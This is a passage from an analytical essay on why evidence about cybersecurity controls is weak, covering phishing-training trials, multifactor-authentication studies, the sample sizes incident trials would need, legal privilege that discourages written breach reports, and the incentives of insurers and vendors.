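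The trial measured the effect of running the programme. If the material works, studying it would have a larger effect. Only people who clicked saw any training, and 44% of staff never clicked in eight months. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24% of them. An employer deciding whether to buy such a programme needs to know the programme's effect, since its own staff will probably skip most of the training too.

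Ho and colleagues also looked for benefits among people who finished the training. Staff who had completed an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking later than staff who had seen one without completing it. Among staff given static pages, each additional completed session was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking. Staff were not randomly assigned to finish the training, so these comparisons are open to confounding. The researchers argue that if the benefit arose because conscientious people finished more training, static pages would show it too. This argument is only partly convincing, because finishing the interactive exercise meant answering every question, while finishing a static page meant scrolling down and pressing a button, so the two tasks may have selected different people. In the randomised comparison, the static groups did almost exactly as well as the interactive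 ones.

The hospital also requires staff to take a general security course every year. Those who had taken it in the past month clicked about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year before. Each person's due date depends on when they joined, so this comparison is less open to confounding than most, although people who put off the course may differ from those who don't.

### Trials at other companies

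In an earlier trial, training appeared to do harm. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed 14,733 employees of a logistics, finance and transport company for 15 months. Each employee received eight fake messages, and half of the employees saw a training page if they fell for one. That half clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 for the other half, and went on to do something dangerous, such as entering a password, 27% more often. One explanation that Lain and colleagues consider is that the page gave employees a false sense that the IT department was protecting them.

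Ho and colleagues suggest that the static format of that page may partly explain the different result. But static pages did not raise clicks in San Diego, so the format alone can't explain it. The company, its staff, the messages and the text of the page also differed, and two trials can't show which of these mattered.

The same trial also tested a technical measure, which had a much larger effect. A third of the employees saw a short warning above each fake message, a third saw a detailed warning and a third saw none. The short warning cut clicks by 64% and the detailed one by 67%, a difference that could be due to chance. These figures are probably close to the best a warning can do, because every fake message sent to the two warned groups carried one. In ordinary use, a filter has to recognise a message as suspicious first, and it will also flag some genuine mail, which could lead people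 to ignore the warnings.

*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) reports a newer trial with 12,511 employees of a US financial technology firm. Staff received video lectures, the lectures plus interactive exercises, or no training, and then each received one fake phishing message. The click rate was 10.5% among trained staff and 9.8% in the control group, a difference that was not statistically significant. Harder messages drew clicks from 15% of recipients and easy ones from 7%, with difficulty graded on a scale from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

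The title overstates the evidence. Most of the firm's staff had to take the training for compliance reasons, so the control group had only 462 people. The 95% interval for the effect of training, calculated from the published rates, runs from a click rate about 2 percentage points lower to one 3.5 points higher. The trial therefore can't rule out a benefit as large as the one in San Diego.

A smaller follow-up by Lain's group, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), did find that training slightly reduced later failures. But according to Ho and colleagues, staff who received only an email warning of consequences for future failures did just as well. This suggests that the benefit came from being reminded that phishing exists. That would also fit the San Diego trial, where people gained a little from pages they barely read.

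### Why studies without a control group look better

Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025) reached a much more favourable conclusion in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*. In 2024 they sent about 13,000 fake messages to more than 1,300 employees of 20 European companies, and required anyone who fell for one to complete a short course. The failure rate fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last quarter, which they describe as a strong and lasting effect of training.

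Everyone was in the training programme, so nobody knows what the rate would have been without it. The study's 31 messages had failure rates from 0% to 36%, so a change in the mix from month to month could produce a fall of this size. Holidays and recruitment also affected the rate. It was lowest, at 2.8%, in August, when many employees were on holiday. New recruits arrived in two main batches and accounted for about a quarter of failures during those periods.

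Tóth and colleagues also report that about 70% of those who failed once never failed again, and credit the immediate feedback. But most people who click once would not click again anyway. If training did nothing and every employee had a 5.1% chance (the study's average) of falling for each of ten messages, about 41% would fail at least once, and 78% of those would fail exactly once.

A different mistake makes training look harmful. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) studied 17 campaigns at a US university, covering 19,341 staff between 2016 and 2020. Staff who clicked on one message, and so saw the training page, had a 20% chance of clicking on the next, compared with 9% for those who hadn't clicked. The page went to people who were already more likely to click, so an analyst who treated these groups as trained and untrained would wrongly conclude that training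 doubles the risk.

Hydari and colleagues used statistical models to separate lasting differences between people from the effect of the latest click. They estimate that clicking raises the chance of clicking next time by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points, less than the raw gap of 11. These estimates don't isolate the effect of the training page, because everyone who clicked saw one. In the San Diego trial, some people who clicked saw an error page instead of training, so the researchers could compare the two groups.

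Laboratory studies often have control groups, but their participants are unusually willing. Ho and colleagues mention one in which volunteers spent 15 minutes on training, while the typical session at the hospital lasted seconds. Such studies can show that people can learn from the material, but an employer also needs to know whether staff will read it.

### From clicks to incidents

The phishing trials have random assignment, a denominator and a clear order of events, but they measure clicks on harmless messages. A real attack usually needs more than a click. The victim may have to enter a password or run a file, and the attacker then has to get past any other controls. The hospital also had to configure its email filters to let the fake messages through, though the filters might have stopped some similar real attacks.

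A drop in clicks also doesn't mean a proportional drop in incidents at an organisation, because an attacker may need only one click. Suppose 100 employees receive a message that each has a 1.8% chance of clicking, independently of the others. The chance that at least one clicks is 84%. If training cuts each person's chance by an eighth, the chance of at least one click falls only to 80%.

Counting clicks can miss a benefit of training, because trained staff might report phishing sooner, which would let the security team remove the message from other inboxes. Lain and colleagues found that employees' reports could reveal a new campaign within minutes. Ho and colleagues did not study reporting, and Rozema and Davis found that training had no significant effect on how many people reported phishing.

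### Account records at Microsoft and Google

Companies that run login services can observe attackers taking over real accounts, which is much closer to an incident. They have published two large studies of second login factors, based on attacks in 2018 and 2022, but neither study was randomised.

Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, examined business accounts on Microsoft's login service from April to September 2022. A simple count of reported takeovers would be too low, since many victims just change their password and tell nobody. Microsoft's specialists therefore reviewed a sample of suspicious sessions and counted the takeovers they could confirm. The researchers then estimated what share of all takeovers these cases represented, a method that epidemiologists use for conditions that people tend to hide:

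estimated takeovers = confirmed takeovers ÷ share of all takeovers that the review covered

| | Accounts with MFA | Accounts without MFA |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed takeovers | 1,525 | 15,195 |
| Share covered by the review | about 2.6% | about 0.21% |
| Estimated takeovers | 59,414 | 7,085,925 |
| Share of accounts taken over | 0.0079% | 1.0071% |

Dividing 0.0079 by 1.0071 gives about 0.0078, which corresponds to the published result that risk was 99.2% lower with MFA. This is better evidence than Microsoft's earlier, widely quoted statistic that 99.9% of compromised accounts did not use MFA, because that statistic does not include how many accounts had MFA and how many did not.

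The result still depends heavily on the second row. Confirmed takeovers differ by a factor of 10, and the estimated coverage of the review contributes another factor of 12. The published figures imply that the two groups were similar in size, so if the review had covered both equally well, the reduction would be about 91%. Meyer and colleagues don't explain why coverage was so much better for accounts with MFA. They also don't adjust for other differences, although an administrator who requires MFA probably takes other precautions too.

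A smaller part of the study is more convincing. Among 128,000 accounts with leaked passwords, the researchers found 7,861 that had MFA and where attackers had tried the password. MFA stopped 98.6% of these attacks. It is unusually clear what would have happened without MFA, because an attacker with the right password would probably have got in. Attackers got past codes sent by text message in 1.66% of cases and past Microsoft's own app in about 1%.

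Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, also started from known attacks. Google asks for further proof of identity when a login looks suspicious, for example because it comes from a new country. The researchers used separate intelligence about stolen passwords and hijacked accounts to identify attackers' logins, then checked how often the attackers passed the challenge.

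| Challenge | Attacks that began with phishing: share blocked | Targeted attacks: share blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt on the user's phone | 99% | 90% |
| Code by text message | 96% | 76% |
| Code from an authenticator app | 94% | too few cases |
| Naming the phone number on the account | 26% | 50% |
| Naming the place of the last login | 10% | too few cases |

The commonly quoted figures of 94% for phishing and 76% for targeted attacks are thus the lowest results among challenges that use a phone or other device. The targeted figures are uncertain because they come from only 453 challenges on 214 accounts. They are also rates per challenge, and a determined attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 24% chance of success, an attacker who tried three times would get in 56% of the time.

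Each company was studying its own product. Everyone who wrote the Microsoft paper worked at Microsoft, and five of the seven people who wrote the Google paper worked at Google. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* warns of publication bias, since a vendor is unlikely to publish a study showing that its product doesn't work. Outsiders can't check the underlying records. Doerfler and colleagues also keep secret some of the signals they used to identify phishers, which makes sense for security but prevents others from repeating the analysis.

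Google later came closer to an experiment by switching on a second login step for people who hadn't asked for it. Kim (2022), in *Making you safer with 2SV*, reports that the company had done this for more than 150 million people, and that 50% fewer of their accounts were compromised. Automatic enrolment removes much of the bias that arises when cautious people choose MFA for themselves. But Kim doesn't explain how Google selected the accounts, or whether it compared them with their own past or with other accounts. SC Magazine says Google compared enrolled accounts with unenrolled ones.

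Google was already challenging suspicious logins on accounts without the second step, which may explain why the 50% reduction is so much smaller than the 99% one. If those challenges stopped most attacks, the second step could only reduce the remainder.

### Why MFA looks near-perfect per account and weak per firm

In Marsh McLennan's claims data, firms without full MFA had events only 1.44 times as often as firms with it, which seems hard to reconcile with a 99% reduction per account. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* suggests that patchy rollout, stronger attackers and the weakness of testing one control at a time may explain the gap.

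At Microsoft's estimated rates, a firm with 1,000 accounts and no MFA can expect about ten takeovers in five months. If it protects all but 50 accounts, it can expect 0.6, a fall of 94%. But its chance of at least one takeover is still 44%, compared with 8% if it protects every account. A study would therefore find MFA much more effective if it counted compromised accounts than if it counted firms with any takeover. The difference would be larger if attackers looked for the unprotected accounts. These figures don't predict insurance claims, since most takeovers don't lead to one, but they show how a few unprotected accounts can undo much of the benefit.

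Exceptions are also likely, because second factors cause trouble for legitimate users. When Doerfler and colleagues challenged people on familiar devices or networks, only 45% entered a code sent by text message, although they could skip the challenge.

MFA also does nothing about attacks that don't involve a login. In Verizon's latest data, attackers used stolen or guessed login details at some point in 39% of breaches. If MFA stopped 99% of those and none of the rest, firms without it would have 1.6 times as many breaches as firms with it. Marsh McLennan's 1.44 isn't far below that. The comparison is rough because the data come from different years and Verizon's victims include firms that already had MFA. Still, a control can stop almost all attacks of one kind but prevent well under half of all breaches.

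The attackers may differ too. Large firms that buy insurance through a broker probably face more targeted attacks than the average account holder, and Google found text-message codes much less effective against targeted attacks. Finally, a yes-or-no question doesn't capture how differently firms implement MFA. All these explanations could be true, and no published dataset records enough about both accounts and firms to show how much each contributes.

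### How large a trial of real incidents would need to be

A trial could settle much of this by randomising whole organisations and counting their incidents. The main obstacle is size, because incidents are so much rarer than clicks. Ho and colleagues calculated that 2,693 employees per group would be enough to detect a 5-point difference in clicks. For incidents, the standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of organisations needed in each group:

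*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ is the yearly incident rate without the control and *p*₂ the rate with it. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real.

If 1% of organisations have a serious incident each year and the control halves that, the term in square brackets is 0.0099 + 0.004975, or 0.014875. Dividing by 0.005² gives 595, and multiplying by 7.84 gives about 4,700 organisations per group. Over a year, only about 47 organisations in the group without the control would have a serious incident, and about 23 in the group with it.

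| Yearly incident rate without the control | Reduction to detect | Organisations per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 900 |
| 1% | 50% | 4,700 |
| 1% | 30% | 14,700 |
| 1% | 10% | 148,000 |

Phishing training cut clicks by roughly a tenth in San Diego. If it cut incidents by the same proportion, a trial would need nearly 300,000 organisations to detect the effect.

Counting less serious incidents too would raise the rate and allow a smaller trial, but the result would be weaker evidence about serious harm. Following organisations for two years instead of one also reduces the number needed. A 1% yearly rate becomes about 2% over that period, and detecting a halving then takes about 2,300 organisations per group.

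These numbers hold only if every organisation does what the trial assigns. Suppose a fifth of the treatment group never installs the control, and a fifth of the comparison group buys it anyway. The incident rate rises from 0.5% to 0.6% in the treatment group and falls from 1% to 0.9% in the comparison group, so the trial needs about 13,000 organisations per group instead of 4,700.

Randomising employees within one firm can't avoid the problem, because they share a network and an intruder who gets in through an untrained employee can also harm the trained ones. The 19,789 people in San Diego therefore count as one organisation for this purpose.

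Firms also have good reasons to refuse to take part. Thousands of managers would have to let chance decide part of their security, and few would agree to go without MFA for a year when their insurers and customers demand it. If a firm in the comparison group had a serious breach, it would have to explain why it had left a known protection off. The financial technology firm's small control group shows that rules can restrict a trial even when it tests a training course.

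### Staggered rollouts

A staggered rollout avoids some of these objections because every firm eventually gets the security control and only the order is random. This is easiest to justify when an organisation can't supply everyone at once. For example, an insurer giving 20,000 customers free round-the-clock monitoring might have only enough staff to connect 10,000 a year. It could fairly choose the first 10,000 by lottery and use the rest as the comparison group until they were connected.

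At a claims frequency of 1.54%, Coalition's figure for 2025, the formula requires about 9,500 firms per group to detect a 30% reduction in one year, so the insurer's plan would be just large enough. The insurer would receive the claims anyway, so it wouldn't need to survey anyone.

The analysis should group firms by the installation date the lottery assigned them, even if some installed the control late. Otherwise, well-run firms that install the control promptly would make it look more effective than it is. The analysis should also compare the two groups over the same months, because attacks rise and fall. If it only compared each firm before and after installation, a quiet year could look like a benefit of the control.

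A staggered rollout can't measure long-term effects, because the comparison ends when the last firms get the security control. Some waiting firms will buy the control themselves, particularly after an attack. Firms with monitoring may also detect intrusions that waiting firms would miss, so the main outcome should be something both groups would notice, such as encrypted systems or stolen money.

Software companies could use the same approach when they change a default setting for millions of customers. Google's automatic enrolment would have been a large experiment if Google had enrolled users in an order set by lottery and measured individual account takeovers. For business products, the lottery would have to assign whole firms, so that the trial could also count attackers who failed at the login but got in another way.

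## Why organisations, insurers and vendors do not produce the data

Much of the information a good study needs already exists. Investigators know how attackers got into the firms they visit, insurers know which customers filed a claim, and software companies know which customers switched on a security setting. But the people who hold this information usually have reasons to keep it private, and after a breach they often have reasons not to write it down.

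### Lawyers and the missing breach report

Customers may sue a US company that suffers a breach. They can use discovery, a court process that forces the other side to hand over documents. A report showing that the company ignored a known flaw would greatly help their case, but two legal protections can allow the company to withhold it. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to get legal advice, including those with experts whom the lawyer hires to help. Work-product immunity covers material that lawyers and their experts prepare because they expect a lawsuit.

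Companies improve their chances of getting these protections by putting a lawyer in charge of the investigation. The security company CrowdStrike reported that outside lawyers directed 49% of its investigations in 2020 (cited in Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023, *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*). Insurers encourage this, and the emergency phone number on many cyber policies connects to a law firm. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) found that four law firms held 38% of the relationships with cyber insurers, and that one firm worked with 80% of the insurers examined. The habits of a few law firms therefore affect a large share of incident records.

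The two papers draw on the same 69 interviews with investigators, insurers, lawyers and others, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Both describe a 2020 court ruling as a turning point. After Capital One, a US bank, lost the data of 100 million customers, its law firm, Debevoise & Plimpton, directed the security company Mandiant to investigate. Mandiant wrote a full report on which controls had failed and what to fix. The court ordered Capital One to give the report to the customers suing it, reasoning that the bank would have needed much the same report for business purposes anyway. The court noted that Capital One had a contract with Mandiant before the breach, and that technical and management staff had received the report.

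Many lawyers responded by avoiding reports. All 23 breach lawyers interviewed said they didn't always encourage a final written report, and about half normally told investigators not to write one. One lawyer estimated that 75% of cases produced a report before the ruling and at most 25% did afterwards. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in under 5% of cases. These are individual estimates, and Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews can't establish how common a practice is.

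Lawyers particularly dislike written recommendations. If an investigator lists nine improvements and the client makes only three, the list could become evidence of negligence after the next breach. When lawyers allow a report, they often edit it. One former investigator recalled two or three days of argument over whether a report could describe a particular server as vulnerable, which is the kind of detail a researcher studying controls would need.

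The reports that do exist are also a biased sample, because some lawyers were more willing to commission one when the client's security had been strong. Suppose a fifth of all firms lack a control and account for 50 of 100 breaches, which makes them four times as likely to have a breach as firms with the control. If lawyers allow reports on 40% of breaches at firms with the control but only 10% at firms without it, there will be 20 reports from firms with the control and five from firms without it. Firms without it then make up a fifth of the reports, the same as their share of all firms, so a control that cuts risk by three-quarters appears to have no effect.

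Insurers rarely see forensic reports on incidents. According to Woods and colleagues, one of the largest US cyber insurers received a report in fewer than 5% of claims. Lawyers usually gave updates by phone, and one broker said lawyers would show insurers slides but forbid photographs. One insurer compared the process to a game of telephone because findings passed from the investigator to the client to the lawyer and reached the insurer jumbled.

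Many lawyers replied that oral advice was enough. Some added that investigators' written recommendations were often generic or a sales pitch for further services. Oral advice may be enough for some clients, but it leaves no record for an insurer or researcher to study later. Investigators also said that technical staff needed written findings to get a budget for improvements and to track progress after colleagues left.

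Lawyers' caution also seems out of proportion to the risk. Most incidents never lead to a lawsuit, and many lawsuits end before discovery, so Woods and colleagues suggest that insurers could ask for written findings on low-profile incidents. Schwarcz and colleagues suspect that some specialist law firms exaggerate the danger because it keeps them in charge of investigations. Ordinary caution could produce the same behaviour, since a client may blame its lawyer for a damaging report but rarely for keeping useful findings from other companies.

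The law of privilege makes records risky to create, but written findings still appear when someone has the power to insist on them. After a breach of payment card data, card industry rules require a certified company to investigate and share the results with the industry's standards council. A US state insurance regulator said it could usually get information from insurers that had suffered breaches, because it could threaten their licences.

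### What later rulings have changed

Recent US rulings have not removed the uncertainty. Debevoise's *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026) describes a 2024 case in which Samsung had circulated an investigator's analysis widely within the company, and the court counted this against its claim of privilege. Debevoise, the firm that directed the Capital One investigation, now advises companies to pay investigators from the legal budget, limit who receives the report and keep repairs out of the investigators' scope. These steps may protect a company in court, but they also keep findings from the people who could use them. Hinshaw's *No Protection for Vendor's Forensic Report in Post-Breach Litigation* advises companies to consider whether to have a written report at all.

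An Australian case shows how a promise to share lessons can weaken a claim of privilege. Attackers stole customer data from the health insurer Medibank in 2022. Medibank told the stock market that it would learn from the incident and share what it learned. It later announced an external review and said it would share the key outcomes "where appropriate". Its lawyers hired the consultancy Deloitte under a contract stating that the work's main purpose was to help them give legal advice. Deloitte wrote three reports, including a root-cause analysis.

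The trial judge decided that legal advice was not the dominant purpose of the reports, partly because of Medibank's public statements. The Federal Court of Australia refused Medibank permission to appeal in March 2026 (*Medibank Private Limited v McClure*). However, Clayton Utz's *Hand em' over! Lessons from Medibank on maintaining legal professional privilege* reports that the trial judge accepted privilege for reports by two other security companies.

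Companies could react by writing reports they are comfortable publishing, or by making fewer promises and writing less. American lawyers mostly chose to write less after Capital One. Even when a company loses its privilege claim, the report goes to the people suing it, not necessarily to researchers.

### Victims pay for disclosure and others benefit

A breached firm would have reasons to stay silent even if it faced no lawsuits. Suppose a full account of a breach would save each of 1,000 similar firms $1,000, but cost the victim $200,000 in lost customers and bad publicity. Publishing it would bring a net benefit of $800,000, but the victim would lose money. In *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore explained many security failures by the fact that the people who could prevent a harm often don't bear all the resulting losses. The same reasoning applies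 to sharing information about failures.

Even technical details that reveal little about the victim's mistakes may stay private. One lawyer told Schwarcz and colleagues that opposing lawyers had refused a request for indicators of compromise, the traces that help other firms recognise the same attacker.

Firms that escaped attack have even less reason to publish. Studies need data on them to calculate incident rates, but a firm that describes its controls gains nothing directly and may help an attacker. Fear of lawsuits plays a smaller part here. One lawyer asked security testers to leave a very bad assessment as a draft, but most interviewees thought legal worries had little effect on security work before a breach. Firms may therefore hold fairly good internal records of their controls that nobody outside can use.

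Some victims benefit from openness. A few lawyers commissioned reports to convince regulators that a client had taken an incident seriously. But this gives the victim a reason to share a favourable account with one regulator, and researchers need much more than that.

### Why insurers keep claims data to themselves

Insurers pay for breaches at many firms, so they seemed well placed to solve this problem. Woods and colleagues quote an early prediction by Anderson, Böhme, Clayton and Moore that insurers would collect data and mine it for advice on the best precautions. Insurers have done some of this, but they have good commercial reasons not to share the data.

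In *The Data that Drives Cyber Insurance*, Nurse, Axon and colleagues (2020) asked a focus group of 12 UK insurance professionals about a dataset that the whole industry would share. None thought it would work, and none was comfortable providing information for it. Companies that had invested in learning to price cyber risk saw no reason to help newcomers compete with them. One participant suggested pooling firms' insurance application forms, but an actuary objected that these were proprietary too and that clients were "insanely protective" of their information.

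Competition also limits what insurers collect, because a small firm may buy from another insurer if the application form is too long. The questions can also be poor. For example, a firm that tests its defences every month might answer no to a yes-or-no question about whether it tests them every quarter. Insurers learned much more after an incident, but the industry's standard claims platform had no easy way to record the type of attack. Staff shared such details by email instead, which made past incidents hard to search and analyse.

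One focus group from 2020 is weak evidence about the industry today, and Marsh McLennan, Coalition and At-Bay have all published claims studies. But these studies contain many ratios and few counts, which fits the same motives. Publishing a striking ratio advertises a company's expertise and may persuade customers to replace a dangerous device, which saves an insurer money. Full counts and adjusted estimates would be more useful to rivals setting prices.

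Insurers also have a financial reason not to demand forensic reports. Their policies often cover lawsuits, and if sharing a report with the insurer destroyed its legal privilege, plaintiffs could use the report in a suit the insurer has to pay for. When Schwarcz and colleagues wrote, no court had squarely decided whether sharing a report this way destroys privilege. An insurer that insisted on reports might also lose customers. Some were starting to insist anyway, though this works only if a report exists. One had drafted a policy requiring customers to hand over every report by an outside investigator, and a foreign insurer had refused to pay a claim until it saw the report.

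### Why vendors rarely publish failures

Security products are hard for buyers to judge. Anderson and Moore applied the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons" theory to them. In such a market, sellers know more about quality than buyers do, so bad products drive out good ones. Suppose a good monitoring product is worth $100 a year per computer and a poor one $40, and half the products on sale are good. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most $70, the average value. If the good product costs $80 to provide, its maker must cut quality or leave the market.

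A security vendor may not know how good its product is. It doesn't hear about every attack the product missed, and it usually can't observe similar firms that bought something else. The theory that makers of good products have a strong reason to publish proof assumes that sellers know the quality of what they sell, so it may not apply to security vendors. Buyers also struggle to distinguish a sound study from marketing.

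Publication bias gives buyers good reason to doubt vendors' results. Suppose 40 vendors each run a trial of a product that does nothing. At the usual 5% significance level, about one of them will get a statistically significant favourable result by chance. If that vendor publishes and the other 39 do not, the public record will contain one success and no failures. The 99% reduction that Microsoft reported for MFA is too large to be such a chance result, but smaller effects in vendors' reports could be.

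Insurers and other outsiders may also hesitate to publish bad results about a named product. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* points out that a vendor could sue for defamation if a study called its product insecure.

Some software licences have restricted the publication of test results. Network Associates, which then owned McAfee antivirus software, told customers not to publish reviews or test results without its consent. In *People v. Network Associates* (2003), a New York court found the wording deceptive and ordered the company to stop using it, but did not outlaw such restrictions in general. In 2017 a US judge refused CrowdStrike's request to stop the testing company NSS Labs from publishing results on its product, which CrowdStrike had made on the grounds that the tests breached its terms.

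These restrictions probably explain little of the gap in outcome data, because they mainly affect people who install a product to test it. Insurers can count claims among a product's users without testing the product, and they have published unfavourable figures for Cisco and Fortinet devices.

### Claims that no event can refute

The way security professionals phrase their advice can also make evidence seem irrelevant. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued this in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016). He begins by noting that a successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure, because someone may break into it tomorrow.

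To refute the claim that a firm must have a certain control to be secure, a critic would need to find a firm that is secure without it. If a firm lacking the control goes ten years without a breach, a defender of the claim can always answer that the firm has been lucky so far. By contrast, a single breach at a firm that has the control refutes the claim that the control is enough to make a firm secure.

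| Claim | What would refute it | Can anyone observe this? |
|---|---|---|
| The control is enough for security | A breach at a firm that has it | Yes |
| The control is necessary for security | A secure firm that lacks it | No |
| The control halves the yearly rate of breaches | Similar rates with and without it, in a large, fair comparison | Yes |
| The control reduces risk by some amount | No reduction at all, however small | Only if the control does clear harm |

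Herley concludes that lists of required controls tend to grow, because a new attack can justify adding a measure but no event can show that an old one was unnecessary. He also argues that claims of necessity give no basis for ranking controls, since every item on the list is equally required.

The claim that a control is necessary for security becomes testable if "secure" means having no serious breach this year. But it then implies that every firm without the control will have a serious breach this year, which is false for almost any control. People who call a control necessary usually mean something weaker, such as that firms without it run a much higher risk.

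That weaker claim is about rates, and evidence can refute it if the claim includes a number. Suppose a vendor says its product halves a 1% yearly risk of a breach, and a trial assigns 4,700 firms to each group. If 47 firms have a breach without the product and 46 with it, the risk ratio is 0.98, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.47. Halving the risk would give a ratio of 0.5, which is outside that interval, so the trial contradicts the claim. The vendor could still claim that the product cuts risk by 10%, which this trial can't rule out. Buyers should therefore ask vendors to state the size of the effect before anyone collects the data.

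Controls do sometimes disappear from official lists. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology dropped its advice on frequent password resets once it was clear that users coped badly with them. Evidence that the resets did harm was enough, without proof that they were unnecessary for security. Herley's argument helps explain why professionals have not demanded better data, since someone who regards a control as necessary by definition sees little reason to measure it. It doesn't explain why researchers who do ask about rates can't get the records.

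### Attackers change and findings age

Attackers respond to defences, so the effect of a control can depend on how many firms have it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 firms have a control, and a gang has time to attack 50 firms a year. It avoids the 100 and breaks into 50 of the others. Researchers would find no incidents among firms with the control and might conclude that it eliminates the risk. If every firm then adopts the control, the gang has to attack protected firms and perhaps gets into 30. Incidents fall by 40%, which is useful but far less than the researchers would have expected.

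Attackers can also switch to a method that the control doesn't address. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* gives the example of fake audio or video of a company's leaders, which can do damage without anyone breaking into the company's network. None of the controls in that review would prevent this. The review left out studies from before 2017 because ransomware had changed the threats so much that older findings might no longer apply.

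Publication also takes time. Marsh McLennan's 2023 ranking used events only up to November 2021. This delay is a bigger problem because a result for one version and configuration of a product may not apply to the next version or to a different configuration.

However, the same review notes that its top controls, such as patching and attack surface management, have been around for decades. They should also stay useful as attackers change which flaws they exploit, because fixing flaws quickly and closing unneeded ports removes many of the attackers' options. Findings about such general practices should therefore stay relevant longer than findings about a particular VPN device.

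The size of the effect of controls such as hardening and patching isn't fixed. Hardening fell out of Marsh McLennan's top four in 2025, although the questions had changed. Patching also depends on public services. US agencies fund a catalogue of known flaws and maintain a list of those that attackers are using, which helps firms decide what to fix first. Woods and Seymour think this support may partly explain why patching does so well in their review. Without those services, the same effort by a firm might achieve less.

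Constant change is a reason to measure more often. Flu viruses also change, and researchers estimate each season how well the vaccine works. They can do this because clinics and laboratories keep testing patients and recording who was vaccinated.

### Are the data missing, or are their owners unwilling?

Researchers disagree about what holds back better evidence, and *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* contains both main positions. It concludes that data availability is the main problem and recommends more government surveys and broader public reporting. Early policy proposals called for governments to mandate the sharing of insurance claims or create a public repository of them.

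But Woods and Seymour observe that brokers and young insurers produced evidence without any such mandate. Brokers can already pool claims because they place business with many insurers. Coalition and At-Bay were both less than eight years old at the time, which shows that an insurer doesn't need decades of records. Woods and Seymour suggest that conventional insurers may have had enough data, but lacked the skill to measure security controls or were too secretive about what they learned.

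Some evidence suggests that insurers lacked skill. One insurer told Schwarcz and colleagues that most insurers didn't know how to read a forensic report, and another said that every insurer was desperate for data but didn't know which data it needed. The old claims platform, which had no easy way to record the type of attack, is further evidence of this.

The gaps in the best industry studies are probably due mainly to companies' unwillingness to fill them, rather than a lack of skill. A company that can match hundreds of questionnaire answers to claims can also state its sample size and compare firms of similar size. Marsh McLennan left both out of its 2023 study, and At-Bay reports its claims frequency only as an index. The data exist, but outside researchers do not have access to them.

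A mandate could make unwilling organisations share data, but a badly designed one could lead them to record less. After Capital One, lawyers stopped commissioning reports because courts might expose them. A law that required firms to hand over whatever reports they had would encourage lawyers to stop commissioning them too. Schwarcz and colleagues propose protecting the materials produced in an investigation, whether or not a lawyer is involved, while requiring breached firms to disclose specific forensic evidence and analysis in a standard form. A firm could not then avoid disclosure by choosing not to write a report. But only breached firms would have to disclose, so researchers would still need insurers or someone else to supply the denominator, which includes firms that had no breach.

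## Attempts to pool incident data

Governments have tried to overcome firms' reluctance to share by ordering them to report incidents, or by offering legal protection if they do. The table applies the five-item test to seven US attempts. Two never got beyond planning. Among the others, only the insurance filings have a denominator, and they contain nothing about controls.

| Attempt | Outcomes | State of controls | Denominator | Order of events | Outside access |
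|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach-notification laws (from 2003) | Yes, for personal data | No | No | Date of the breach only | Some public lists |
| Anonymous incident repository (planned from 2014, never opened) | Planned | Planned | No | Planned | Not settled |
| Bureau of Cyber Statistics (proposed 2020, never created) | Planned | Possible | Possible | Possible | Published statistics |
| Threat-sharing under the 2015 Act | Rarely | No | No | No | Participants only |
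| State insurance filings | Yes, claims | No | Yes, policies | No | Totals only |
| Reporting law for critical infrastructure (CIRCIA, 2022, not yet in force) | Yes | Victims only | No | Yes, for victims | Summaries, no right to the data |
| Cyber Safety Review Board (2022 to 2025) | Yes, a few cases | Yes, in detail | No | Yes | Published reports |

### Breach notices and threat indicators

California's breach-notification law took effect in 2003, and by 2018 every US state had one. These laws require an organisation to warn people when someone may have stolen their personal data. A notice doesn't have to describe the organisation's security controls, and few lawyers would advise including that information.

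Some authorities publish the notices they receive. The US health department, for example, lists reported breaches of health data that affect 500 or more people. Researchers can sometimes find the information missing from these notices elsewhere, as the two hospital studies did by matching breaches to separate records of hospitals' security technology. But this works only in industries where someone already keeps such records.

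The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from legal liability when they share threat information with one another or with the government. They mostly share indicators, such as the address of an attacker's server or the fingerprint of a malicious file, which let other firms quickly block the same attack. The Act's definition of an indicator covers the harm an attack caused, but companies don't have to report that harm or the victim's defences. If 1,000 firms receive an address and three have a breach anyway, the system has no record of those breaches or of what the other 997 firms did differently.

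Congress keeps renewing the 2015 Act for short periods. It was due to expire on 11 December 2026, and a House bill introduced three days earlier would extend it to 19 March (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). Three dozen business groups want a ten-year renewal (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*). Renewal would help firms block attacks but wouldn't produce outcome data.

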